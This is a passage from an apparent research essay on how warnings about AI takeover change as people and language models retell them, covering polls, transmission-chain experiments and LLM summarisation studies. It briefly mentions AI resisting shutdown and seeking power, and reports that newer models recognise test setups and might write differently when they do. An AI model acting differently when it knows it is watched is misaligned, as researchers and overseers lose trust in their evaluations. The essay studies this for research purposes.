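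Menon and Zhang found that, with the three dates combined, the forecasts modestly increased worry about unemployment but didn't meaningfully change when people expected to lose jobs or whether they supported retraining or a basic income. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry on its own. The researchers suggest that people found a distant forecast more credible. But worry didn't differ significantly between people given early dates and those given later ones, so the study doesn't show that distant threats frighten people more.

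One explanation for the small effects is that people who already think AI will destroy jobs learn little from another expert saying so. Menon and Zhang instead describe beliefs about automation as "stubborn". Their results don't distinguish between these explanations, but a researcher could do so by warning the same people about a danger they had never considered.

### Newcomers and experts at a Harvard talk

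The best evidence on how familiarity with the takeover argument affects reactions to it comes from a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes.

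*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. Each person chose one of seven ranges, and the average estimate, calculated from the midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

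| Earlier exposure to the argument | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing about the argument, and judging from the totals, this person's estimate also rose. People with only a little exposure also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience.

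This pattern resembles Jagiello and Hills' finding that people who knew more about a hazard changed their opinions less. The pattern isn't explained just by experts having no room to go higher, because estimates before the event weren't significantly related to familiarity. But the apparent fall among experts is based on two people and could easily be chance (p = 0.25).

The survey has other weaknesses. It had no comparison group, and people who attend a talk about AI possibly killing everyone are not typical. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some may have felt pressure to raise their estimates, although the survey was anonymous. Attendees rated their earlier exposure to the subject only after the event, so those who had just changed their minds may have decided that they hadn't known much about it. That would exaggerate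 the difference between newcomers and experts.

Still, an hour of argument appears to have changed newcomers' views a great deal, and one who raises an estimate from 50% to 70% will start from that higher estimate when they hear the next warning. The event doesn't show what these people would have told a friend the next day. The survey named the danger for them, as in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, so they could answer it without being able to explain why an AI system would seek power.

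### Should campaigners start with everyday harms?

If listeners will turn a warning about AI takeover into one about jobs anyway, a campaigner might prefer to talk about jobs from the start. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend roughly this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, but for different reasons. Public concern about existential risk hadn't produced a mass movement, and they argue that psychology explains why. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives. Unemployment and harm to children are much easier to picture.

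An October 2025 study tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

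Trippenbach and colleagues still want policy to address existential risk. They hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which governments could then use against catastrophic risks too. They cite as a precedent the way separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became a single environmental agenda. They acknowledge that a campaign could instead get no further than something like parental controls for chatbots.

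In Jain's poll, a quarter of voters thought AI was likely to end humanity but didn't treat it as a leading issue, so persuading more people that the danger is real may not be enough to make them act.

But the message test can't show that warnings about existential risk fail, because it forces people to rank messages. Some theme has to come last even if all six would make people sign a petition. Each theme also had only three messages, so one could change its average considerably. An unpopular message about an AI therapist did this to mental health, and different wording might have improved the result for existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues say they lack direct experimental evidence that their psychological explanations apply to AI.

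The message people find most compelling may not change the most minds. People probably find job-loss warnings compelling partly because they already agree with them. Menon and Zhang's warnings about jobs hardly changed what people thought, while the catastrophic headlines and the Harvard talk both made people take a less familiar danger more seriously. These studies measured different things in different audiences, so they don't prove that takeover warnings are more persuasive than job-loss warnings.

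A bigger problem is that job loss, the theme that won the test, seems unlikely to produce the policies the strategy needs. Trippenbach and colleagues use chatbot-related suicides to illustrate how everyday harms can lead to safety testing and audits. But people worried about unemployment could reasonably ask for retraining or a basic income, and neither would stop an AI system from seizing power. In the researchers' focus groups, people rarely connected the risk to their jobs with political action and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The argument for spillover is therefore stronger for campaigns about children than about jobs.

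Suppose a campaigner's message says that AI threatens jobs now and could escape human control later. Most listeners already expect the claim about jobs, so it should survive retelling, but the claim about control will survive only if every reteller includes it. A campaign that covers only everyday harms may build support for regulating AI, but people are unlikely to learn the takeover argument from it.

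### The robot revolt that everyone has seen

Trippenbach and colleagues observe that films and television series such as *The Matrix*, *Terminator* and *Westworld* have given the public reference points for AI escaping control, so the idea of AI takeover may already be familiar. A listener who misses part of the takeover argument might therefore fill the gap by imagining a robot revolt.

Ron Theusch, a truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed about the AP-NORC poll, worried mainly that self-driving trucks would take his job. He also brought up *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody," and said that people relate to it. A warning about AI takeover could remind him of either the film or the threat to his job.

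Whether a listener takes a warning about AI as a worry about jobs or as a film plot would depend partly on how it is worded. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener thinks a remark about AI has a 60% chance of being about job loss and a 20% chance of being about a robot revolt. If they hear only the slogan "AI could take over", and both kinds of speaker are equally likely to say that, job loss remains three times as likely. But suppose they hear a longer argument, which says the system would resist attempts to switch it off, and this is ten times as likely to come from someone describing a robot revolt. By Bayes' rule, the relative weights are then 0.2 × 10 = 2 for a robot revolt and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for job loss, so the robot revolt is more than three times as likely.

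The low ranking of rogue AI in Anthropic's survey doesn't count against this. Many people have seen killer robots on screen without worrying about them, so the story can be a familiar way to understand AI risk even if few people fear it. We also can't tell from the ranking whether the film version would be more alarming. A listener who believes it could describe a massacre, while one who treats it as science fiction could pass it on as a joke. Trippenbach and colleagues fear that people will dismiss AI takeover as something that belongs with superhero villains. That reaction was probably less common by September 2026, when two thirds of Americans in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity.

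One survey gives a further reason to expect that listeners would drop the step about training. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, showed 960 Americans scenarios in which an imaginary chatbot went wrong. Most recognised failures visible in the chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but people often missed problems that began earlier, when developers designed the system or collected its data.

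A study of retelling could check whether participants understood the argument or were remembering a film by also asking each of them why the AI would want power. Someone who says that training may have given it goals nobody chose has understood the argument, while someone who says that it woke up and hated its makers is remembering a film.

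## When people stop favouring bad news

Someone who reads a frightening article about AI doesn't have to mention it to anyone, but participants in most chain experiments, including the one by Bebbington and colleagues, have to retell the material they are given. Negativity bias might look weaker if people could decide what to tell and to whom.

Stubbersfield's review of the evidence uses three stages of transmission that Eriksson and Coultas proposed in 2014. People choose what to read or listen to, they remember and retell it, and they choose whether to pass it on. A bias at one stage can cancel a bias at another. Suppose people are 1.3 times as likely to read a warning as a reassuring article and 1.2 times as likely to remember it, but only half as likely to pass it on. The warning would then spread only 0.78 times as much as the reassuring article (1.3 × 1.2 × 0.5).

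### Choosing what to read

Some evidence suggests that people prefer bad news at the first stage. Stubbersfield reports that Eriksson and Coultas let participants choose urban legends by headline, and that the more disgusting legends attracted more readers. In another experiment, people took more interest in negative news. But when Stubbersfield and two colleagues asked people to rank headlines in 2015, headlines about threats were no more popular than those about social relationships. That experiment had no neutral headlines, so threats might still be more popular than ordinary news.

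People can also notice a threat quickly without wanting to read about it. Someone might spot the word "extinction" before anything else on a page and scroll past because of it. Stubbersfield adds that fearful people pay more attention to threats, and that some people are much more curious than others about morbid subjects. The people who finish an article about AI takeover may therefore be unusually worried or unusually curious, and they will write the first retellings.

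### Sharing a story without retelling it

People can share an article online without remembering or even understanding it. Acerbi tested whether the biases seen in retelling also affect this kind of sharing by showing 1,200 British participants the stories from the chain experiments. Each person read three stories on different subjects, and saw either a neutral version of each or one with a negative, threatening or disgusting detail. Half said whether they would share each story anonymously on a large site such as Reddit, and the others said whether they would share it with friends on their favourite social network.

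The table compares the version with the detail to the neutral version. The odds come from converting Acerbi's regression coefficients.

| Detail | Did retellers preserve more of the story? | Odds of sharing anonymously | Odds of sharing with friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Yes (p < 0.001) | 1.9 times as high (p < 0.001) | 1.8 times as high (p = 0.010) |
| Threatening | Yes (p < 0.001) | 1.3 times as high (p = 0.213) | 1.2 times as high (p = 0.428) |
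| Disgusting | No clear difference (p = 0.189) | 0.7 times as high (p = 0.046) | 0.9 times as high (p = 0.769) |

People still preferred the negative story when they had a choice. The result for threats seems to count against the amplification of takeover warnings, which are about a threat. But both estimates for threats were above 1, so the experiment doesn't rule out a modest preference for sharing them. Acerbi also points out that small preferences could grow on a real social network, because users would see the more popular version more often.

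The evidence that threats fare differently in retelling and sharing is also weaker than it looks. When Acerbi counted only the details that differed between versions, instead of the whole story, threatening details had no advantage in retelling either. Participants' ratings also differed more between the two versions of the negative story than between the versions of the other stories. The negative story may have done well because this larger difference made the effect of a bias stronger.

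People didn't want to share most of the stories. They agreed to share 27% of them anonymously and 18% with friends. Acerbi suggests that the stories had little to do with participants' own lives, and that people who share with friends also have a reputation to protect.

*Message self and social relevance increases intentions to share content* (2022) supports the first explanation. In six studies of 3,727 American adults, people were more willing to share messages they considered relevant to themselves or to people they knew. This held for messages about health, voting and climate change, whether sharing with a wide audience or one person.

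If the same is true of AI, job-loss warnings probably have an advantage at this stage. An office worker can easily think of a friend whose job is at risk, while a warning about AI seizing power is no more relevant to that friend than to anyone else. People's choices and expectations would then both favour job-loss warnings, and takeover warnings would become rarer.

### When participants preferred cheerful stories

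Van Leeuwen, Parren and colleagues (2018) challenge amplification more directly in *Individual choose-to-transmit decisions reveal little preference for transmitting negative or high-arousal content*. In two of their six online studies of US residents, participants more often chose to pass on positive, calm stories than negative, exciting ones about threats and social interactions.

These stories differed in both tone and excitement, so people may have been avoiding excitement more than bad news. A defender of amplification could also argue that a preference between short stories is weak evidence about how people pass on warnings. Most people would rather tell a friend something pleasant, but they would still warn a friend who drives over an unsafe bridge every day. That argument works best for dangers the listener can avoid, and an AI takeover would be harder to avoid than a bridge.

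Two of the other studies examined whom people want to tell. Participants were more willing to tell friends than strangers or acquaintances they disliked about stories that provoked disgust, fear, anger or sadness. Van Leeuwen and colleagues thought people might do this to gain support from their friends, but only some of the studies fit that explanation. The researchers concede that no major theory of how people pass on information easily explains their results.

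Participants also preferred to pass on stories that they had modified themselves. If people treat AI warnings in the same way, someone who has changed "could take power" to "will take power" may be keener to repeat the argument than someone who remembers it accurately. So may someone who has turned it into a story about jobs. Letting people choose what to retell could therefore speed up both amplification and attenuation toward priors, because people would most want to tell the most altered versions.

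### Friends and strangers

In an experiment with 425 participants, researchers varied the social context in which people passed on a story containing good and bad news. The bad news survived better in every context, but its advantage was smaller when people were more closely connected. The researchers concluded that people's social goals can moderate their preference for bad news.

A weaker bias can still add up, but it needs many more retellings to have the same effect. In the earlier example, survival rates of 70% for negative statements and 60% for positive ones made a balanced message 68% negative after five retellings. Suppose that among friends the rates are 66% and 64%. The message would then be only 54% negative after five retellings, and it would take about 25 to reach 68%. Few conversations are likely to be passed on that many times, so a bias this small would rarely change the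 tone much.

People favour bad news less when they are closely connected, yet they are more willing to tell friends than strangers about upsetting things. These findings can both be true, because friends may hear more of everything, including bad news, while each account they hear is better balanced. Acerbi's participants were less willing to share with friends than anonymously, but posting to all one's friends at once is different from confiding in one of them.

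People might include more good news for friends because they want to be liked. *Social transmission favours the morally good over the merely arousing* used retelling chains to test whether people favour moral content in general, accounts of bad behaviour or accounts of good behaviour. They favoured good behaviour, perhaps because talking about it helps people bond and avoid making a bad impression. The illustrative takeover argument includes little good behaviour, but it does mention researchers working on better tests. Someone who doesn't want to depress a friend could well keep that detail and even expand on it.

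Gossip seems to work differently. *When the dirt sticks* predicts that impressions of people, both good and bad, become more negative when someone passes them on. If this extends to organisations, retelling the takeover argument might make AI companies sound increasingly reckless. That could make the message more negative without making the AI systems sound more dangerous.

### Stressed people wrote calmer messages

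*Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* found that people under stress did not spread the most alarming messages. Before reading about triclosan, 73 of the 141 participants had to give a three-minute speech about why they deserved a job, in front of two interviewers who showed no emotion. They then counted down from a four-digit number in steps of 17, starting again after each mistake. The other 68 did easier versions of these tasks with nobody watching.

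Everyone then read the articles about triclosan and wrote their messages. Among the unstressed participants, 43% of all statements were negative, compared with 37% among the stressed (p = 0.007). The articles raised concern by 23 points on a 100-point scale in the unstressed group and by 11 in the stressed group.

About half of this 12-point gap arose because the stressed group was already more concerned before reading, averaging 33 points compared with 26. After reading, the stressed group averaged 44 and the other group 50, a difference of 6 points. The lower influence that the researchers calculated for the stressed group therefore partly reflects its higher starting point.

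The researchers suggest that the body calms itself after a threat has passed, and that the stress hormone cortisol helps by turning attention away from bad news. In their analysis, the rise in cortisol accounted for about 5 of the 12 points, but it didn't explain why stressed participants' messages were less negative.

There are reasons to doubt that stress would calm a discussion of AI. The stressful task had nothing to do with triclosan, and the researchers suspect that people might become more alert to bad news if the risk itself were causing the stress, as it is for someone frightened by a takeover warning. Participants who reported more stress at the start of the experiment also wrote more negative messages (correlation 0.205, p = 0.015), but stress may not have been the cause. And although stress made the articles less persuasive, both groups ended up more worried about triclosan than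 before.

This experiment also didn't test whether stressed people would raise the subject of triclosan themselves, which is the choice that matters most outside the laboratory. The researchers told participants to write to someone about it.

### What happens if believers talk more

*Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* distinguishes forces that affect whom people interact with from forces that affect what they pass on, and compares them to selection and mutation in biology. The three-claim example has so far included only the second kind.

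Suppose that people who believe the takeover claim speak about AI three times as often as everyone else. Each listener still hears one remark and samples an interpretation in the usual way. If T is the share of people who believe the takeover claim, the share of tellers who talk about takeover is

3T / (3T + 1 − T) = 3T / (1 + 2T).

If 10% of people believe in takeover, 60% in job loss and 30% in misuse, the tellers are therefore 25% takeover, 50% job loss and 25% misuse. With 80% of remarks heard correctly, a listener adopts takeover with a probability of 38.2% if the teller meant takeover, 6.6% if the teller meant job loss and 7.5% if the teller meant misuse. The next share of takeover believers is

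0.25 × 0.382 + 0.50 × 0.066 + 0.25 × 0.075 = 0.147, or about 15%.

Repeating the same two steps raises the takeover claim's share to 18%, then 19%, and it levels off at about 21%. Job loss settles at 52% and misuse at 28%. The threefold advantage in speaking only doubles the takeover claim's long-run share.

By then, takeover is the most common subject, with 44% of tellers talking about it and 37% about job loss. Yet listeners are still two and a half times as likely to come away with the job-loss claim as the takeover claim. Counting what people say about AI would therefore give a very different impression from asking listeners what they heard.

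The advantage would matter much more if people expressed themselves clearly. When takeover believers are rare, each one reaches about three times as many listeners as other people do. If listeners hear 80% of remarks correctly, each believer produces 3 × 0.38 = 1.14 new believers, barely enough to replace themselves. At 95%, the figure rises to 3 × 0.77 = 2.3, and the claim can spread widely.

| How often takeover believers speak, compared with others | Long-run takeover share, 80% heard correctly | Long-run takeover share, 95% heard correctly |
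|---|---|---|
| A third as often | 8% | 3% |
| Equally often | 10% | 10% |
| Twice as often | 15% | 56% |
| Three times as often | 21% | 66% |

Here, unlike in the original example, clarity affects where the drift ends as well as how long it takes. Clearer conversations help whichever side talks more. If people who believe in takeover are embarrassed to raise the subject, clearer conversations make their claim rarer. Misunderstandings keep the claim more common in that case, because some listeners mistake remarks about jobs or misuse for remarks about takeover.

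The threefold difference is invented. In Acerbi's experiment, the negative detail less than doubled the odds of sharing. But that was one detail in a short story, whereas some people bring up AI in nearly every conversation and others never mention it. The most talkative people may also have extreme priors, which would add to the outsized influence that Navarro and colleagues found.

The calculation may also understate the long-run effect, because it keeps the listeners' prior at 10% even when 44% of tellers are talking about takeover. But if talkative believers keep telling the same few friends, they will reach fewer new listeners than the calculation assumes.

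Who speaks also affects how alarming a message becomes. Suppose half the audience in the triclosan model has a concern of 0.65 and the other half 0.3. If everyone speaks equally often, the average teller's initial concern is 0.475, and a message tends to become more alarming if more than 53% of its statements are negative. If the more concerned half speaks three times as often, the average rises to about 0.56 and the threshold falls to 42%. A slightly reassuring message could then become more alarming even though nobody in the audience has changed their mind.

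### Where amplification is most likely

People are most likely to amplify a warning when they retell it from memory to others they don't know well. The role of memory is better supported, because several studies found that negative details help stories survive retelling, while the evidence on social closeness comes mainly from one experiment with a story. Applying either finding to warnings about AI is an inference.

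Memory can also make a warning more alarming, even when people don't favour bad news. In experiments with more than 5,000 participants, researchers paid people to listen to economic forecasts and record themselves passing them on. The recordings lost much more of the information about a forecast's reliability than of the forecast itself, because the reliability information was less likely to come to mind. This happened under several payment schemes. A person who hears that AI "could" take control may similarly forget the "could". The same process would also make a reassuring message more confident, so it increases alarm only if the original message was a warning.

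Conversations between close friends should amplify bad news less. It's less clear which danger they will end up discussing. They may know each other's worries well enough to recognise a takeover warning, or they may turn to the threat to jobs because that danger is most relevant to their lives.

Someone who forwards an article unchanged chooses only whether to send it, so the takeover argument and the reassurances both stay intact. Acerbi's results suggest that people are more likely to forward negative articles, though perhaps not threatening ones in particular. But someone who adds a comment above the link has written a short retelling, and a busy friend may read only that.

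## What language models do to warnings when they retell them

A warning about AI may now pass through a language model before a person reads it. Readers can ask a chatbot to summarise an article, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that models write part or all of a growing number of online news stories, often by paraphrasing existing ones.

The usual explanations for why people change messages don't obviously apply to models. Models weren't shaped by natural selection to heed warnings, and they have the whole article available while summarizing it, so they don't have to rely on memory as people do. But they learn from text that people wrote and could pick up people's preferences from it.

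### An early chatbot kept the bad news

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT the material from five earlier experiments with people. They asked it for a shorter version and said it could leave things out. They ran five chains of three steps for each experiment, using each summary as the next text to summarise.

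One text was a story about a girl flying to Australia, which Bebbington and colleagues had earlier passed down chains of people. ChatGPT kept about 12 percentage points more of the bad events (such as sitting near a man with a nasty cold) than of the good ones (such as a move to business class). It also turned most ambiguous events into bad ones, as people had.

The preference for threats was much larger. In a report on an invented brand of running shoe, ChatGPT kept about 52 percentage points more of the statements about dangers, such as a strap that could cause sprained ankles, than of the other statements. However, the report was meant to help a friend who wanted to buy the product. A good summary for a buyer would mention the risk of injury and leave out how the company analyses the way people run, so ChatGPT could produce this result without a general bias towards threats.

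Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that ChatGPT's preferences came from its training text, which contains a lot of negative and threatening material because people like to preserve it. They thought later models would probably share these preferences, but the evidence since then is mixed.

In *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT retell 116 happy and sad stories, with the same instructions as people who had already retold them in chains of three. Human raters judged that the stories stayed about as happy or sad as the originals, whether people or ChatGPT retold them. This is compatible with Acerbi and Stubbersfield's result, because they counted which parts of the original survived, while the raters also considered what the retellers had added.

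Most readers see something closer to a single summary than to a chain of retellings. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) tested four older models and found that most of them changed a text's framing in about 15% of summaries. For news interviews, 7% to 9% of summaries turned a neutral text negative, and at least as many turned a negative text neutral. So on average, these summaries wouldn't have given readers a more alarming picture of the news.

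### People invent and models cut

Breithaupt and colleagues found a larger difference in how much humans and ChatGPT invent when they retell a story. In each human retelling, 55% to 60% of the concepts were new. ChatGPT condensed a story in its first retelling and afterwards mostly replaced words with synonyms.

In one story, a lonely older man's wife is often away looking after their grandchild. He likes to talk about politics, and his neighbours escape by saying they have work to do. By the third human retelling, the man and his wife fight about politics, so she prefers to be with her grandson. ChatGPT's three versions stayed much closer to the original, but they presented the neighbours' excuse as fact, with the neighbours declining "due to work". More recent models also seem to be less inventive than people. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that people's stories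 were less predictable than those of several current models.

In experiments published in February 2026, Ghafouri and Ferrara found that a model retelling texts mostly left gaps empty, whereas attenuation toward priors predicts that retellers will fill them with something familiar. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps from nearly every starting text, using Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each step, a new copy of the model received only the previous message and the instruction "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." None of their texts was about AI risk, so everything that follows about takeover warnings is an inference.

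The first text was a 195-word news article about renovating libraries. It shrank to about 50 words, and on average 8.8 of its 26 tracked details survived. Most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The model deleted details without replacing them, and the text stayed on its subject.

If Gemini retold the illustrative takeover argument in the same way, it could drop the sentences about unchosen goals and resistance to being switched off, leaving little more than the ambiguous "AI could take over". A human reader might then think the message was about jobs, even though the argument would not have become one about jobs inside the chain.

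Readers of the final library article answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for readers of the original. They also rated it as less informative, so some of them probably noticed that something was missing, and readers who notice a gap can look up the source.

### What happens to the word "could"

Hedges were among the first things the models dropped. The first retelling of the library article left out at least half of its hedges, which suggests that even one AI summary might remove the "could" from a takeover warning.

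The article contained only two hedges, though, and dropping a hedge makes a message more confident only if the claim it qualified is kept. One was a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase". Other claims by officials disappeared just as quickly as the hedges, so many of the final versions may have left out the doubts about the project.

Ghafouri and Ferrara's second experiment is a better test. They wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, with the same facts but different levels of certainty. They called the link to weight "speculative" in the most cautious text and "mathematical fact" in the most confident. The originals ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps, they had all moved to around 4.4, with 0.6 points between the highest and the lowest.

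If the same happened to AI warnings, a researcher who thinks takeover is barely possible and an activist who thinks it is certain would end up sounding about equally sure. Gemini would make a "could" sound more certain, as forgetful people do, but it would also make a "will" sound less certain. Warnings that were already alarming would therefore become calmer, and readers could no longer tell from the wording how confident the author had been.

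It isn't clear that 4.4 is a general default, because all ten texts were about the same subject. A well-informed person who thought the evidence on sweeteners was fairly good would also tone down "mathematical fact" and strengthen "speculative". Gemini's training may have given it a similar view of sweeteners. If so, texts about a better- or worse-supported claim would end up at a different number. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with several claims, some well established and some doubtful. Until then, we can't predict how certain a takeover warning would sound at the end of a chain.

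People trusted the moderate versions more. On a seven-point scale, average credibility rose from 3.8 to 4.4 for hedged texts after the chain, and from 3.4 to 4.3 for assertive ones. Readers also became more willing to share the hedged texts (4.2, up from 3.2). The originals were deliberately written to sound too cautious or too confident, so an ordinary article would probably gain less. Still, a model's version of an AI warning could depart from the original and also be more likely to spread.

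### Anxiety turned into hope at the last step

Ghafouri and Ferrara tested what happens to strong feelings by writing five posts in the voice of someone starting a new job, ranging from flat to ecstatic. When retold, the most intense post fell from 6.8 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale of emotional intensity, and the second most intense fell from 5.1 to 1.5. A moderately excited post lost less than one point. This suggests that an outraged or terrified takeover warning would lose more of its intensity than a measured one. But these posts were mostly cheerful, and a model that tones down excitement won't necessarily tone down fear.

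Another five posts told the same story with different emotions, including anxiety about failing in the new job. A language model judged which of the five emotions best described each version. After the hundredth step, Gemini rewrote the text once more with a new instruction, "Share it to a human reader, in one version".

| Emotion in the original post | Still the main emotion after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After one more rewrite, for a human |
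|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 100% | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 99% | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 100% | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 38% | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 16% | 4% | 1% |

Nearly all the anxious posts were still anxious after copies of the model had retold them to each other 100 times. A single rewrite for a human reader then changed most of them, and 55% became mainly hopeful.

The judge had no "neutral" option, so it may have labelled some bland texts as hopeful. That can't explain the whole change, because the average tone of the anxious posts also rose to 5.1 on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is very positive. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that mentioning a human reader triggered Gemini's training to be helpful, which here meant being positive.

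If a chatbot did this to the illustrative takeover argument, it might keep the threat but add two encouraging sentences about promising safety research and the value of public debate. Those sentences would lower the argument's negative share from 75% to 50% and make the warning much less alarming.

There are two reasons to expect a smaller effect on real warnings. Encouragement is a natural response to someone nervous about a new job, but less natural in a summary of a report about a hazard. Also, the only texts Gemini rewrote for humans had already been through 100 steps, so the experiment doesn't show what it would do with a fresh article. That would be easy to test, and it matters more to most readers than the other 100 steps do.

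### When takeover has to compete with other risks

News articles about AI often discuss several dangers at once, and a short summary can't include them all. Ghafouri and Ferrara studied this problem using arguments about housing and about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. Each text had two "strong" arguments, which people think of readily, and two "weak" ones. The weak arguments about housing were valid but required a causal chain or reasoning about procedure. For example, denser housing reduces driving, which lowers emissions.

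The researchers listed eight key phrases for each argument and counted how many survived 100 steps. When the arguments competed, 25% of the phrases from strong arguments survived, compared with 14% from weak ones. The results for four of the eight arguments show how much competition mattered:

| Argument | Type | Phrases surviving when sent alone | Phrases surviving among rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
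| A university should protect free speech | Strong | 18% | 27% |
| The speaker's visit could lead to violence | Strong | 28% | 29% |
| Denser housing would cut emissions | Weak | 34% | 14% |
| The speaker could harm the university's reputation | Weak | 38% | 15% |

Across all eight arguments, competition lowered the average for the weak ones by 15 percentage points and for the strong ones by 3. The difference between these drops could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but the test probably had little power, since it compared only four arguments of each type.

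The order of the arguments may also have helped the strong ones, which came first and third in both texts, while the weak ones came second and fourth. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* found that a passage's position affects how well a model's summary preserves it. Counting phrases also means that a good paraphrase is scored as a loss.

Like the argument about emissions, the takeover argument needs several steps to get from how developers train a system to why that system would seek power. In an article that also covers fraud and unemployment, it would be the argument most likely to be cut. A campaigner could keep it from competing with those topics by sending it on its own.

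However, polls from September 2026 suggest that AI catastrophe now comes readily to mind for many people, which would make the conclusion that AI could cause one a strong argument even if the reasoning behind it is weak. A summary might then keep "AI could wipe us out" and drop the explanation of how. The argument about violence lost nothing to competition, and readers of the final version of that text rated safety as more important than readers of the original did (4.4 compared with 4.0 out of 5).

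Disagreement between people also tended to disappear. A text on data privacy began with three attributed perspectives, and on average fewer than one remained recognisable after 100 steps. Prescriptive language, such as "ensure" or "prioritize", nearly tripled. A sentence such as "some researchers fear that AI systems will seize power, while others doubt it" could end up as "AI policy must balance innovation, safety and oversight". That version isn't alarming, and it hardly describes any danger, even a familiar one such as job loss.

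### How much depends on the instruction

Asking Gemini to share "the important parts" implied that it should leave things out. Many people given the same instruction would omit hedges, minor arguments and emotional phrases. Acerbi and Stubbersfield explicitly asked for a shorter text in their prompt, and they acknowledge that they didn't test other wordings.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 studies that use language models to simulate social behaviour, shows that a few words in the instruction can change the result. The researchers repeated an earlier telephone-game experiment in which 15 copies of GPT-3.5 passed a text along a chain. The original instruction told each copy to relay the message "as accurately as possible". The researchers removed those words and ran 100 chains, five from each of 20 texts. Similarity to the source fell by about 0.011 more per step than before,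 or about 0.16 more over 15 steps, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

The researchers also asked models to retell messages "as inaccurately as possible", and the results didn't differ significantly from those with the plain instruction (p = 0.079). They interpret this as a sign that models distort messages naturally, but a p-value so close to the usual cutoff is weak evidence that the two instructions have the same effect. The similarity measure also doesn't show whether warnings became more or less alarming, since a warning can become less similar to its source by losing either its reassurances or its threat.

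In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) compared three instructions across six older models, in chains of 50 steps. They estimated how strongly each instruction pulled texts toward a common endpoint by fitting a line to scores at the start and end of the chains. The same arithmetic applies to people whose retellings move toward the level of alarm they expect. But Perez and colleagues avoid calling the endpoint a prior, because models may not have expectations in the way people do.

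The pull was weakest when models were told to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, stronger when they were told to take inspiration from it, and strongest when they were told to continue it. Repeated rephrasing largely preserved how positive or negative the texts were, while the two looser instructions led to more positive final texts. So a chatbot asked to reword an AI warning faithfully will probably keep a similar tone, but one asked to write a new post based on the warning may produce something more cheerful.

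The endpoint also depended on the model. For instance, GPT-3.5 shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini lengthened them. So the Gemini results may not apply to other chatbots, or even to later versions of Gemini. A brief search found no replication with another model and no experiment that passed a warning about any hazard down a chain of current models, but it could easily have missed one.

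Another problem for future experiments is that newer models are better at recognising them. In the PIMMUR audit, six models from 2026 correctly identified what a simulation was meant to study in 65% of cases, compared with 51% for earlier models in a smaller pilot. This seriously weakens research that uses models as stand-ins for human retellers. It matters less when the subject is how models themselves summarise, but even then a model that recognises a test of negativity bias might write a more balanced summary than it would for a reader who pastes in a news story.

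### When models use each other's articles as sources

Testing a single summary may not be enough to predict what happens when models rewrite one another's articles. In one comparison by Perez and colleagues, text from Mistral-7B was less abusive than text from Llama3-8B after one step, but after nine steps the Llama3-8B text was much less abusive. A model that hardly changes the tone of an AI warning in one rewrite could change it a great deal over several.

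*When Generated Information Returns* (October 2026) examined the use of model-written articles as source material for new ones. False claims appeared in full more often, but the articles explicitly endorsed them less often. These effects varied between facts and models. An article can pass on a claim without endorsing it by reporting that someone believes it.

Takeover warnings might spread the same way. One article could report that "some experts predict AI will seize power, though many disagree", and the next could repeat the prediction with more doubt. The claim would then become more common, but articles would present it more sceptically. But the experiment was about false claims, and models may treat a disputed prediction differently.

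## How three AI takeover claims were retold in public

Journalists and politicians can look at a warning while they retell it and quote it word for word, whereas most participants in retelling chains have to rely on memory. Journalists also usually add a headline. Three prominent warnings give some idea of what happens under these conditions: a one-sentence 2023 statement about extinction, a 2025 book and a remark in a November 2026 lecture.

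The retellings compared below came from web searches in December 2026, with a preference for outlets that have different kinds of readers. Striking coverage was probably easier to find than dull coverage. Three cases chosen this way can show that a change happens, but not how common it is. A retelling counts as more alarming than the original if it makes the danger sound larger, sooner or more certain. No second coder checked these ratings.

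### The extinction statement of 2023

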